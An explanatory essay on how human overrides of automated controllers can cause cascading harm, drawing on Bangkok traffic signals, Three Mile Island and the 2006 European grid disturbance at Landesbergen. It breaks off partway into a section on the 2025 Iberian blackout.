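# When Operator Overrides of Automated Controllers Cause Cascading Harm Elsewhere

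## What is an operator override, and how can it cause harm elsewhere?

An operator override is a human action that replaces, disables, halts or contradicts what an automated controller is doing or has instructed. An automated controller is a device or program that measures a system and acts on it without waiting for a person. Examples include an autopilot, the software that sets railway points from the timetable, and the rule an exchange uses to reject orders priced too far from the last trade. Nearly all automated controllers give people some way to intervene. Presumably most overrides do what the operator wanted and go unreported.

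An override can cause harm elsewhere when the system is coupled, meaning that its parts share flows, resources or assumptions, so a change in one part alters conditions in another. The override can fix the operator's immediate problem but move it elsewhere, perhaps to a neighbouring grid region or a trading firm uninvolved in the original fault. If the displaced problem causes another failure, and each failure makes the next more likely, the result is a cascade.

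### An everyday case: police at the traffic lights

Traffic signals show the pattern on a small scale. The New South Wales government developed the SCATS system in the 1970s, and it now runs signals at more than 65,000 intersections. SCATS measures traffic with detectors and uses the measurements to set the cycle length (the time in which every approach gets its turn), each approach's share of green time, and the offset (the lag between a green light at one junction and the green at the next). Staff can intervene by hand, and the software logs each intervention.

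Some of the clearest measurements of what happens when people override automated controllers come from Bangkok in 1985. The traffic signal controllers there followed a fixed plan by the clock and did not measure traffic, so they barely count as automated. Police switched them to manual for several hours a day. May and Montgomery, in *Control of Congestion at Highly Congested Junctions*, compared days of police control with days on which improved automatic timings ran. At a junction two kilometres from the next set of signals, total delay on the best automatic day was about 3 percent higher than on the police day that followed. At four junctions spaced 350 to 900 metres apart on one busy road, total travel time was 6 percent lower on the automatic days than under police control, and 21 percent lower on the one automatic day without a serious incident.

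The police did well at one junction and worse at four linked ones. At the lone junction, the officers seem to have watched the congested eastern approach from the control box and tried to keep it clear. When a junction has no near neighbours, what an officer sees from the box is a fair picture of the whole problem. *Control of Congestion in Highly Saturated Networks* (Quinn, Montgomery and May, 1988) also points out that an officer there can respond at once to a change in traffic, which a fixed plan cannot do. Where junctions are close together, officers can't see enough from the box. Police at the four linked junctions ran cycles of up to eight minutes. Cycles that long keep some drivers waiting at a long red, and their queue can reach back across the previous junction and block drivers going elsewhere.

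The first computed timings for the four junctions also caused blocking, and engineers made 18 adjustments in five days, one of which moved an offset by 57 seconds. Quinn and colleagues ran a larger trial in 1987, with mixed results. The queue on Rama I Road usually stretched beyond the local police precinct. It averaged 426 metres under police control and 295 metres under automatic control, although the police commander had expected shorter cycles to lengthen it. But car journeys timed along another main road took 24 to 60 percent longer on the automatic days, which also had worse weather and more incidents.

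Cities are still debating manual overrides of traffic signals. In 2025 Bengaluru's police commissioner, Seemant Kumar Singh, told the Deccan Herald that "manual intervention is key". In December of that year, *How Bengaluru rewired its traffic signals to beat gridlock* (Singh, 2025) reported over 95 percent automation and less than 5 percent manual overrides, even at peak hours. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, an AI agent has controlled signals at 62 junctions since June 2026. A commentary in The Beijing News (2026) called for a proper manual takeover plan so that a sensor or network failure does not cause confusion across a large area.

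### Four kinds of override

It helps to separate overrides by the condition in which they leave the controller.

- Contradicting an instruction. The controller tells a person what to do and the person does something else. The controller keeps running, and other people and machines may still be counting on its advice. This is what happened over Überlingen in 2002, when an airliner's crew obeyed a ground controller's order to descend while their collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb.
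- Switching a controller's mode. The controller stays on but follows a simpler rule, or waits for a person to press the button. Bangkok's police did this. Whatever the fuller mode had been doing for the neighbours stops, often without any alarm.
- Disabling a limit. The controller goes on working without one of its guards, as when staff at the London Metal Exchange suspended the automatic price limits on nickel in March 2022.
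- Halting or rolling back. Someone stops the controller, returns it to an earlier version, or undoes what it has already done.

Halting is often the cautious choice. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial process control that automation researchers still cite, Bainbridge (1983) calls automatic shutdown the straightforward answer where shutdown is simple and cheap. She considers it harder to deal with processes that somebody must stabilise because they cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in the air. A grid, a busy railway and a market in the middle of a price spike also belong in this class. For these, a useful concept is the safe state, in which a stopped controller leaves the whole system, and not only itself, free of danger.

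Stopping something can also remove a function that nobody knew it had. *The danger of hidden functional roles (2021)*, a blog post on software operations, describes a hypothetical company that tries to reduce risk by freezing all new code for a while and switching off Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to test whether the rest can cope. But frequent releases and random shutdowns also restart servers, which can clear slow faults. Without those restarts, the faults have time to grow.

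### Four routes by which the harm travels

An override can shift flow onto parallel paths. Suppose three identical power lines carry 900 megawatts between two regions, 300 each, and each can safely carry 400. An operator disconnects one for a good local reason. The other two immediately carry 450 each, because electricity redistributes itself over the remaining paths. A protective relay then disconnects one of them for overload, and the last line faces the full 900. Drivers also move to other routes, but more slowly. Between April and July 1985, the total traffic entering Bangkok's four linked junctions rose by only 5 percent, while changes on individual approaches ranged from minus 23 to plus 41 percent. The April counts were taken during a school holiday, but May and Montgomery attribute part of the shift to drivers choosing new routes in response to conditions and to the way the police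 ran the lights.

An override can also cause harm by breaking an assumption that other controllers rely on. Two aircraft on a collision course receive matched instructions, one to climb and the other to descend, and each instruction is safe only if the other crew obeys theirs. The offset between two sets of traffic lights creates the same dependence, with lower stakes. The second junction turns green when the first should have released its traffic. If an officer is holding the first junction at red, the second shows green to an empty road and delays traffic on its side streets unnecessarily.

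An override can also cause harm by drawing down a reserve that others share, though the operator may see no danger in it. A market depends on liquidity, which means having enough willing buyers and sellers that a trade can happen without moving the price much. A firm that stops its trading program in a panic protects itself but leaves slightly less liquidity for everyone else. If many firms do this in the same minute, almost nobody is left to trade with. Similarly, particular plants and devices hold a grid's voltage steady for all users, including those who don't know which plants they depend on.

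Delay in queues is the slowest of the four and usually the easiest to undo. A held train or a long red light delays the traffic behind it by minutes, and these delays add up until the queue eventually blocks traffic unrelated to the original problem. Because this takes time, someone can in principle notice and reverse it, whereas power flow redistributes too quickly for anyone to step in.

### Why competent people do this

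*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, describes three ways in which adaptive organisations fail: exhausting their capacity to adapt as disturbances pile up, relying too long on methods that used to work, and working at cross-purposes. Overrides that cause harm elsewhere fit the third pattern, which means behaviour that is "locally adaptive but globally maladaptive". The officer who clears the eastern approach is doing the job well by every measure available at the control box.

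Bainbridge's paper explains why an operator's local view is often incomplete. People who run a process by hand keep a mental picture of its current state. Building that picture takes time, and she notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do so. Someone who has been watching automation has no such picture, so if they must act quickly, they act on minimal information. Their manual skills have also faded, so they may make the process oscillate around its target and then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own correction is the cause. A good controller can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. She also cites a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that holds generally, overrides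 will cluster when a coupled system can least tolerate a mistake.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that some accidents follow from the structure of a system and that no amount of training will remove them. In a tightly coupled plant, a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to the others. If the parts also interact in ways nobody planned, the operators cannot understand what is happening, so they assume something more familiar and act on that. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, pumps were forcing water into the reactor to replace lost coolant. The operators saw pressure rising in a connected vessel, the pressurizer, feared that it would fill completely, and cut the pumps back. Pressure in the core was falling at the time. Their action relieved the pressurizer at the expense of the core, whose condition they could not read,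 and over half the core melted. Perrow points out in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that the operators had followed their training.

The same entry describes a dilemma relevant to overrides. Tight coupling requires central decisions because the whole system is visible only from the top, but unexpected interactions require local decisions because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of small failures. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without massive redesign.

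Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this view is too pessimistic. They agree that coupling is dangerous, but argue that engineers choose it, usually for efficiency, and can partly undo it. In their main example, air traffic control, controllers work in separate sectors with tightly managed handovers, and aircraft fly far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it matters. Perrow concedes much of this in his own entry, where he writes that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many systems can operate with that kind of slack. On either view, an override is least likely to hurt others when there is slack between the operator's part of the system and the parts that affect them.

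### Telling a harmful override from an unlucky one

An override that came before a disaster did not necessarily cause it. To judge whether it did, it helps to ask what the automation was doing at the time, what the operator could see, who suffered the harm, and what would probably have happened without the override.

The last question is usually the hardest. Conditions for answering it were nearly ideal in Bangkok, where the same junctions ran under both kinds of control within a fortnight, but the answer still depended on which day had the rainstorm. A blackout or a mid-air collision happens only once, so investigators have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened from models and logs, or from judgement.

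A second difficulty is the choice of cases to study. Perrow complains that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and ran without trouble. The nuclear industry had one such comparison. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the same kind of pump, for the same reason, as operators at Three Mile Island did two years later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity, the operators soon found the faulty valve, and the core took no damage. That the same override had such a different outcome suggests that the system's safety margin matters at least as much as the override itself.

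Some of the most famous cases are manual interventions but not overrides, because no automated controller was in charge. A manual intervention is any human action on the system, and an override is one kind. The dispatchers whose switching action set off the European blackout of 2006, for example, were operating the lines themselves.

| Case | Was an automated controller in charge? | What people did | Main route of harm |
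|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok traffic signals, 1985 | Yes, though it followed a fixed plan | Switched mode | Queues |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Cut back a safety system (close to halting) | Stayed almost entirely inside the plant |
| European grid, 2006 | No | Manual intervention | Flow to parallel lines |
| Iberian grid, 2025 | In part | Switched the mode of a power link to France; also switched lines by hand | Voltage support, a shared reserve |
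| Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | Contradicted an instruction | The other aircraft's system assumed obedience |
| Railway signallers and automatic route setting | Yes | Mostly switched mode | Queues |
| US share prices, May 2010 | In part: many trading programs paused themselves first | Halted, or declined to restart | Liquidity, a shared reserve |
| London nickel market, 2022 | Yes | Disabled a limit, then halted trading and cancelled trades | Liquidity, and traders who had relied on the cancelled deals |

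The purely manual cases are good evidence of how harm spreads, because opening a power line affects the neighboring lines in the same way whether a person or a program opens it. But since these cases involved no automation, they do little to show that people should have left it alone.

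## Why did a switching action in one German substation cut power across Europe in 2006?

On the night of 4 November 2006, dispatchers at the grid company E.ON Netz closed a switch in a substation at Landesbergen, in northern Germany, to take some load off a busy power line. Automatic protection disconnected the line two seconds later. Fifteen seconds after that, the grid of continental Europe had split into three parts, and customers as far away as Portugal were losing power. This was a manual intervention rather than an override, but investigations published by regulators and the grid operators' association show in unusual detail how power moves onto parallel paths.

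### How power divides among parallel lines

Operators of an ordinary power line cannot choose how much it carries. They decide which plants run and which switches are closed, and the flows follow from the physics. The power on a high-voltage line is approximately

P = V² × sin(δ) / X

Here V is the voltage and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, which increases with the line's length. The angle δ measures how far the voltage wave at the sending end is ahead of the wave at the receiving end. Lines that connect the same two points have the same voltage and angle, so power divides between them in inverse proportion to their reactance, and a line with half the reactance of another carries twice as much power.

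Suppose the three lines in the earlier example are unequal and carry 500, 250 and 250 megawatts, and each of the two smaller ones can safely carry 400. If an operator opens the large line, the other two carry 500 each, 100 over their limit.

An operator can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose 1,200 megawatts flow between two regions over paths P and Q, each with a reactance of 0.4, so each carries 600. Path P consists of two stretches, one after the other, with a reactance of 0.2 each. The second stretch is getting close to its limit. The operator closes a switch that brings in a spare line alongside the first stretch, which looks like relief because there is now more wire to share the load. But two equal lines side by side have half the reactance of one. The first stretch drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and path P as a whole from 0.4 to 0.3. Its share of the total becomes

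(1/0.3) / (1/0.3 + 1/0.4) = 4/7

so its flow rises from 600 to about 686 megawatts, while Q falls to about 514. On the first stretch, each line carries only 343, so the operator's intuition was right there. The second stretch, which the operator wanted to help, carries 86 megawatts more than before.

### The N-1 criterion

Under the N-1 criterion, grid operators must run the system so that losing any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant, does not start a cascade or cut off a significant amount of consumption. The remaining equipment has to handle the extra load. *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, published in January 2007 by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, calls the rule a basic principle of power system operation.

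Meters on the lines cannot show whether a grid meets the criterion, because the criterion concerns a loss that has not happened yet. Someone has to remove each element in turn from a model of the grid, calculate the new flows and compare them with the limits. In the example with unequal lines, every line starts within its limit, but the grid does not meet the criterion because losing the large line would overload the other two. The grid would meet the criterion if the regions exchanged no more than 800 megawatts.

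Deliberately opening a line makes the test stricter, because the criterion then applies to the lines that remain. With the large line open, either of the other two must be able to carry everything alone, so the regions can exchange only 400 megawatts. An operator who calculates only the flows after the planned opening, for an exchange of 800 megawatts, will find exactly 400 on each line and no violation. E.ON's staff made this kind of incomplete calculation on 4 November.

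### The ship and the rescheduled outage

The Meyerwerft shipyard in Papenburg sends its cruise ships down the river Ems to the North Sea. A double-circuit 380-kilovolt line from Conneforde to Diele crosses the river too low for a large ship to pass safely while the line is live. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's report on the disturbance, *Bericht über die Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem* (2007), E.ON had switched this line off for ships 14 times since 1995.

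In September, the shipyard asked E.ON to switch off the power line at 01:00 on 5 November so that the *Norwegian Pearl* could pass under it. E.ON provisionally agreed and told its two affected neighbours, the German company RWE Transportnetz Strom and the Dutch company TenneT. Both ran N-1 calculations and found that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. The companies also reduced the capacity for power trade between Germany and the Netherlands during the outage, by 350 megawatts on E.ON's section of the border and later by another 159 megawatts on RWE's.

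At about noon on 3 November, the yard asked E.ON to bring the outage forward by three hours, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON agreed, expecting that higher consumption and less wind at the earlier hour would reduce the flow from east to west. It did not tell its neighbours, and it omitted the outage from the forecast file it sent to all of Europe's operators that evening. UCTE's report is inconsistent about what E.ON checked that day, mentioning a new analysis in one passage and only an estimate from experience in another. Bundesnetzagentur found no N-1 calculation by E.ON on either 3 or 4 November.

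RWE and TenneT learned of the new time at about 19:00 on 4 November. By then it was too late to reduce trade, because the auction rules treated the capacity already sold as firm. The reductions agreed for 5 November therefore gave no protection. TenneT did adjust a phase shifter at Meeden, a transformer that moves some power onto other paths by changing the angle δ.

At 21:29, E.ON calculated the power flows with the Ems line out and found that they would stay within limits. Its staff assumed from experience that the grid would withstand a further loss. RWE did run an N-1 calculation and found its own grid secure, and both neighbours agreed to the switching. E.ON opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39.

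After the disturbance, the UCTE committee ran the calculation that E.ON had left out and found that losing either of two other lines, Bechterdissen–Elsen or Elsen–Twistetal, would have overloaded a third, Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, and disconnected it at once. RWE had missed this because it tested only the loss of its own lines and its links to neighbours, not the loss of lines inside E.ON's grid. UCTE's rules at the time did not specify how far into a neighbour's grid an operator had to look, so RWE could truthfully report that its own grid was secure even though the combined grid was not.

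### One line with two sets of limits

When the Ems line was switched off, the flow on the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which connects E.ON's grid to RWE's, jumped by more than 600 megawatts. Each company had a relay at its own end of the line, and the two relays were set to different amperages.

| Setting | Landesbergen end (E.ON) | Wehrendorf end (RWE) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous capacity of the line | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
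| Main alarm | 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Automatic disconnection | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

The relays at the two ends of a line can properly have different settings because, as Bundesnetzagentur explains, a relay in a meshed grid has to suit the equipment connected at its own end. But either relay can disconnect the whole line, so the lower setting limits how much current the line can carry. E.ON's internal rules let dispatchers exceed the alarm value by up to 25 percent for a short time while they looked for a remedy. On this line that meant 2,500 A, 400 A above the setting of RWE's relay.

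E.ON's dispatchers said they did not know RWE's settings. RWE said it had last sent them in writing in September 2003. It mentioned its limits again by telephone at 21:41 that evening, when the current was about 1,780 A, just below RWE's alarm level. E.ON had already received warnings from other lines, but its staff saw no need to act immediately because of the 25 percent rule. At 21:42, they cleared the ship to pass.

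### The last few minutes

Between 22:02 and 22:10 the flow on the line rose by about 130 megawatts. Trading schedules routinely change on the hour, and UCTE attributes about 70 megawatts of the rise to shifting exchanges between Germany and the Netherlands and about 30 to power plants that raised their output. ERGEG's *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), a report by the European energy regulators' group, found no support in the data for E.ON's description of the change as sudden and unforeseeable.

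By 22:07 the current on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf was about 1,900 A, and RWE telephoned E.ON to ask for urgent action. E.ON's dispatchers decided to join the two busbars at the Landesbergen substation, which are the heavy conductors that its lines connect to. E.ON normally kept them apart to limit short-circuit currents when a particular power plant was running, but that plant was not running on 4 November. The dispatchers estimated, without doing a calculation, that joining the busbars would reduce the current on the Wehrendorf line by about 80 A. In their hurry, they did not consult RWE.

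The dispatchers closed the coupling at 22:10:11. In the committee's later simulation, this raised the current by 67 A and the flow from 1,225 to 1,274 megawatts. As in the example of path P, the new connection probably made it easier for power to reach the line they wanted to relieve. The relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line at 22:10:13. Adding 67 A to 1,900 A does not reach 2,100 A, so the current had presumably kept climbing in the three minutes after RWE's call.

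E.ON told investigators that connecting a grid more tightly typically evens out the flows, but ERGEG notes that this assumption was wrong on the night of 4 November. The assumption may well be right most of the time, but it was learned on the normal grid and was least reliable with the unusual layout in place that night. The Ems line was out, several other lines were down for weekend maintenance, and a temporary arrangement during building work at the Borken substation blocked another route from east to west.

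### Three separate grids

A smaller line near Bielefeld tripped at 22:10:15, and the Bechterdissen–Elsen line tripped at 22:10:19. The cascade then spread south through Germany and Austria to Croatia and Hungary. By 22:10:28, the grid had split into three parts.

Everything connected to one alternating-current grid runs at the same frequency, 50 hertz in Europe. The frequency falls when consumers take more power than plants produce and rises when they take less. The western part, from the Netherlands to Portugal, had been importing about 9,000 megawatts from the east, and its frequency dropped to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. The north-eastern part had a surplus of roughly the same size, and its frequency peaked at 51.4 hertz. The south-eastern part was short by only about 800 megawatts, and its frequency settled near 49.7 hertz.

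In the west, automatic load shedding, which deliberately cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, stopped the fall in frequency. Relays across the region do this when the frequency approaches 49 hertz. The relays and a few manual actions cut off about 17,000 megawatts of consumption. That was almost double the missing import, because the west also lost about 10,900 megawatts of generation, much of it from wind farms and small heat-and-power plants, which typically disconnected at 49.5 hertz. More than 15 million households lost power. The French regulator CRE's *Rapport d’enquête sur la panne d’électricité du samedi 4 novembre 2006* (2007) gives a figure of about 5 million affected customers in France alone.

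The size of the power cuts had little to do with distance from Landesbergen. Relays cut off 400 megawatts of consumption in the western half of E.ON's own grid and 6,460 megawatts in France. Portugal lost 19 percent of its load, while the Netherlands, which borders Germany, lost 3 percent. UCTE attributes these differences mainly to national shedding plans, which used different thresholds and amounts, and to small measuring errors in relays, which mattered because the frequency stayed so close to 49 hertz.

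The north-east, by contrast, had too much power. Wind turbines that had disconnected because the frequency was too high reconnected automatically a few minutes later, while operators were still trying to reduce the surplus. Lines there became badly overloaded, and Polish and Czech power plants had to cut their output to offset the extra wind power. Automatic load shedding prevented a wider blackout that night, but automatic reconnection, which nobody had designed for a split grid, made the recovery harder.

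Operators reconnected the western and north-eastern parts at 22:47, after several failed attempts, and the south-east two minutes later. They worked mostly without knowing the state of the whole grid, and many did not learn until the next day that it had split into three. UCTE nevertheless defends this decentralised recovery, arguing that agreeing on a common plan would have taken longer and that the overloaded north-east might have split further in the meantime.

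### Why the operators chose switching over redispatch

The usual alternative to switching is redispatch, which relieves an overloaded line by reducing generation on the side the power comes from and increasing it on the receiving side. E.ON had used redispatch several times for similar overloads around Landesbergen, including once during an earlier outage of the same Ems line.

German law and E.ON's own procedures put it second. Under the Energy Industry Act of 2005, as it stood at the time, operators had to work through their options in a fixed order:

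1. Measures within the grid, such as switching lines and busbars, which cost nothing directly.
2. Measures that operators buy under contract, including redispatch and counter-trading (a trade in the opposite direction to the flow).
3. Emergency measures, if the others were insufficient or time was too short. These included cutting trades already confirmed, ordering plants to change their output, and load shedding.

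Trying free measures before paid ones makes sense for keeping costs down, but a dispatcher also needs to know how long each measure takes and how certain its effect is. Coupling a busbar takes seconds, while redispatch under E.ON's contract took at least 15 minutes to start. E.ON had 26 minutes between the telephone call at 21:41 and the alarm at 22:07, enough for redispatch if it had thought it necessary. After the alarm it had three minutes, too few to start redispatch.

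The law allowed redispatch to start earlier, once switching could no longer make the grid secure, and an N-1 calculation at 21:40 would have shown the staff that they had a problem. RWE considered raising the output of its plants at Ibbenbüren and Emsland, but that form of redispatch was unavailable because both were already running at their maximum. ERGEG also thinks E.ON could have reconnected the Ems line in time, though that would have depended on where the ship was.

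### Was the busbar coupling the cause?

UCTE's committee wrote that the hurried coupling "cannot be considered as a cause" because E.ON's grid was already insecure. It named two main causes, the breach of the N-1 criterion and poor coordination between operators. This is partly fair, because from 21:39 onwards the loss of either of two other lines would have had the same result, and a slightly larger drift in the flow might have too. But it was the coupling that triggered the failure. Without it, whether the line would have held until E.ON could restore the Ems crossing is unknown, since outages for ships usually lasted two to four hours.

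The committee was also not neutral. Its members came from the grid companies, its chairman worked for TenneT, and it relied on the companies' data without auditing it. The regulators had no independent data either, but they had less reason to be lenient and agreed with the committee on both main causes.

Eleven days after the disturbance, E.ON blamed "errors of human assessment" and ruled out technical failure, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). Bundesnetzagentur accepted that the staff had made wrong decisions but called this explanation one-sided. Germany's other transmission operators generally had software that repeated the N-1 calculation automatically, usually every 15 minutes, so their staff saw results without having to request them. E.ON's dispatchers had no such tool and had to start each calculation by hand, choose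 which loss to assume, and work through the cases one at a time. It is not surprising that nobody ran the calculation during a tense half-hour full of telephone calls.

Bialek, a power engineer, had studied the blackouts of 2003, including one that began with a line in Switzerland and cut off almost all of Italy. In *Why has it happened again?*, he argues that the 2003 and 2006 blackouts had the same underlying cause. He says Europe's operating procedures date from a time when monopolies mostly served their own regions, so each company looks after its own area, none sees the whole system, and the procedures cannot deal with large cross-border trades. His account fits the 2006 record well, but it doesn't explain why E.ON, alone among the three companies involved, skipped the calculation for its own grid.

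E.ON's dispatchers judged the effect of an action from experience gained under other conditions, and they trusted limits that applied only to their own end of a shared line. A person who overrides a controller in a hurry can easily make the same mistakes, although the dispatchers themselves had no automated decision to override and, if anything, too little automation.

### What the investigators recommended

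UCTE made five recommendations. The first was to tighten the N-1 rule by having operators simulate losses outside their own area, run the calculation regularly with a link to their alarms, and test planned remedies numerically beforehand. A numerical test would have shown that the coupling at Landesbergen would make things worse. UCTE also recommended a master plan for large disturbances, common standards for coordination and joint training, a platform showing the state of the whole European grid in real time, and more control over generators, including holding small plants to the same frequency requirements as large ones.

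Bundesnetzagentur wanted all German transmission operators to run automatic N-1 calculations at least every 15 minutes, with a list of situations in which staff must run extra ones. It also wanted operators to compare the relay settings on every shared line, make sure that the current values are available in the control room, and tell their neighbours about any switching action that could cause congestion as soon as they have fixed its time. ERGEG thought that voluntary rules were the deeper problem, because UCTE's handbook bound its members only by contract. It proposed legally binding European security rules for 2008 or 2009.

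E.ON addressed the most obvious gap first, and by February 2007 it was preparing to open a newly equipped control centre that would run N-1 calculations automatically and repeatedly. UCTE, which had begun revising its handbook before the disturbance, promised to report by the end of 2007 on how far its members had carried out the recommendations. The European Commission did not adopt its binding regulation on the operation of transmission systems until August 2017.

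## Did calming the grid's oscillations help cause the 2025 Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than half a minute. In the half-hour before, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had taken several measures to calm oscillations, which are regular swings in power and voltage. These measures also raised the average voltage, and they very probably contributed to the blackout, which was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. It is much less certain that the grid would have survived without the measures, because several other things went wrong in the last minute.

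Most of the measures were manual interventions, like the switching at Landesbergen in 2006. One was clearly an override: operators took a direct-current link to France out of an automatic mode, in which it behaves like an ordinary power line, and set it to carry constant power.

### Oscillations and damping

The large spinning generators on a grid turn in step. When they drift apart, the power flowing between them pulls them back, like springs between heavy weights. After a disturbance, the generators in one region may speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and then the reverse. This is an inter-area oscillation, and power, frequency and voltage all swing with it. Maio's University of Liège slides, *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, list sudden changes in load and large transfers over weak connections as typical causes. A forced oscillation occurs when one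 malfunctioning plant or device keeps pushing the grid at a steady rhythm, and the swings last until it stops.

Engineers use the damping ratio, ζ, to describe how fast a natural oscillation dies away. The size of each swing is the size of the one before multiplied by

e^(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

With a damping ratio of 20 percent, each swing is about 28 percent as large as the last. That figure rises to 73 percent with a ratio of 5 percent, and to 94 percent with a ratio of 1 percent. At 0.2 hertz each swing takes five seconds, so the oscillation halves in about three seconds at 20 percent damping but takes almost a minute at 1 percent. If the ratio is negative, the swings grow. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, describes keeping the ratio above 5 percent as good practice.

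Operators can quickly calm the oscillations by sending less power over the weak connection or by putting more lines into service alongside it. In the power-flow formula from the 2006 case, both reduce the angle δ between the two regions, and a smaller angle strengthens the pull that keeps generators in step.

### Why a lightly loaded line raises voltage

Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that does no net work. It moves into the electric and magnetic fields around equipment and back out a hundred times a second. By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. A surplus raises the voltage, and something nearby has to absorb it because reactive power travels poorly over long distances.

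A high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, set out the full equations, which simplify to roughly

net reactive power produced = B × V² − X × P² / V²

Here B depends on the line's capacitance, X is its reactance, P is the power it carries and V is the voltage. The first term hardly changes with the power carried, but the second, which is the line's absorption, grows with the square of that power, so halving the power cuts the absorption to a quarter.

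Suppose a 400-kilovolt line is 200 kilometres long, has a reactance of 60 ohms and produces 120 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power).

| Arrangement | Produced (Mvar) | Absorbed (Mvar) | Net (Mvar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line carrying 1,000 MW | 120 | 375 | −255 |
| One line carrying 500 MW | 120 | 94 | +26 |
| Two such lines carrying 250 MW each | 240 | 47 | +193 |

Halving the power sent over the line changes it from absorbing a lot of reactive power to producing a little. Then adding a second line, which takes half the remaining flow, makes that surplus about seven times larger. Both remedies for an oscillation therefore raise the voltage.

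### What the operators did

Voltage in Spain had been unsteady since about 10:30. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes a rise of about 30 kilovolts in five minutes shortly after 11:00, during which transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two substations in Zaragoza. EPRI puts the rise at about 45 kilovolts.

The first major oscillation, at 0.63 hertz, began at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes. Voltage swung by up to 30 kilovolts. According to Modern Power Systems, the expert panel investigating the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, considered this a forced oscillation. Red Eléctrica traced it to a solar plant in Badajoz, in the south-west, that was generating about 250 megawatts. The oscillation returned at 12:16.

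The second major oscillation ran from 12:19 to 12:22, at about 0.2 hertz. This time the whole peninsula swung against the rest of continental Europe. Both oscillations lowered the average voltage, so low voltage looked like the more pressing danger.

The operators followed a protocol agreed between Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, RTE. The protocol dates from an oscillation in December 2016, which operators stopped by reducing the flow of power between Spain and France.

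| Measure | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting 400-kilovolt lines | 10 or 11 lines | In stages from 11:10 |
| Fixing the power of the direct-current link | 1,000 MW from Spain to France | After the 12:03 oscillation |
| Cutting exports to France | By 800 MW, to 1,500 MW | After the 12:03 oscillation |
| Cutting exports to France again | By 500 MW, to 1,000 MW | Under way from 12:22 |
| Cutting exports to Portugal | By 545 MW, to 2,000 MW | Under way from 12:27 |

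Sources differ slightly on the number of lines. A Spanish government committee counted ten circuits in a report published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, while *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) gives eleven.

The direct-current link runs between Santa Llogaia in Spain and Baixas in France. In automatic mode, its controller measures the difference in voltage angle between the two ends and sets the power to roughly what an alternating-current line would carry. When the angle swings, the link's power can swing too. Fixing the power prevents this, but it also stops the link from adjusting if one country suddenly runs short of power. Red Eléctrica (2025) said in a press statement that the fixed mode had been highly effective at damping oscillations over the years.

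Red Eléctrica agrees that the reconnected lines and the export cuts raised the voltage, the lines immediately and the cuts more gradually as power plants followed their new schedules. It does not list the link's mode change as a cause of the rise. But the override had an indirect effect. Once planned exports to France fell to 1,000 megawatts, the link carried all of them, so the ordinary lines across the border had a planned net flow of zero.

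The choice of which plants to turn down made the voltage rise larger. Red Eléctrica selected them by price across the whole country, and the cheapest offers came mostly from solar plants in the south. Power from there had been crossing much of Spain on its way to France, so turning those plants down reduced the load on many lines at once. The solar plants also operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that, at a power factor of 0.98, reducing output by 500 megawatts removes about 100 Mvar of absorption.

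To calm the oscillations, operators had to reconnect some lines that had been taken out of service to keep the voltage down. EPRI notes that Spain disconnects an unusually large number of lines for this purpose.

### Reactors switched by hand

Shunt reactors are coils that absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Spanish operators connect and disconnect them by hand, so switching them was manual intervention, not an override. When the oscillations pulled the voltage down, the operators disconnected reactors to bring it back up. The government committee lists eight disconnections between 12:04 and 12:24. After the second oscillation the voltage began to rise, and between 12:26 and 12:28 the operators connected five reactors. They had just disconnected three of these, including one at Morata that had been off for four minutes.

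ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) credits the reconnected reactors with helping stabilise the voltage until 12:32. At that point, about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. The operators could not connect the rest in time because each reactor required a decision and a manual command.

EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link. N-1 software typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so after this much switching, its latest results no longer match the grid. EPRI could not establish which tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or what they showed.

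### The last minute

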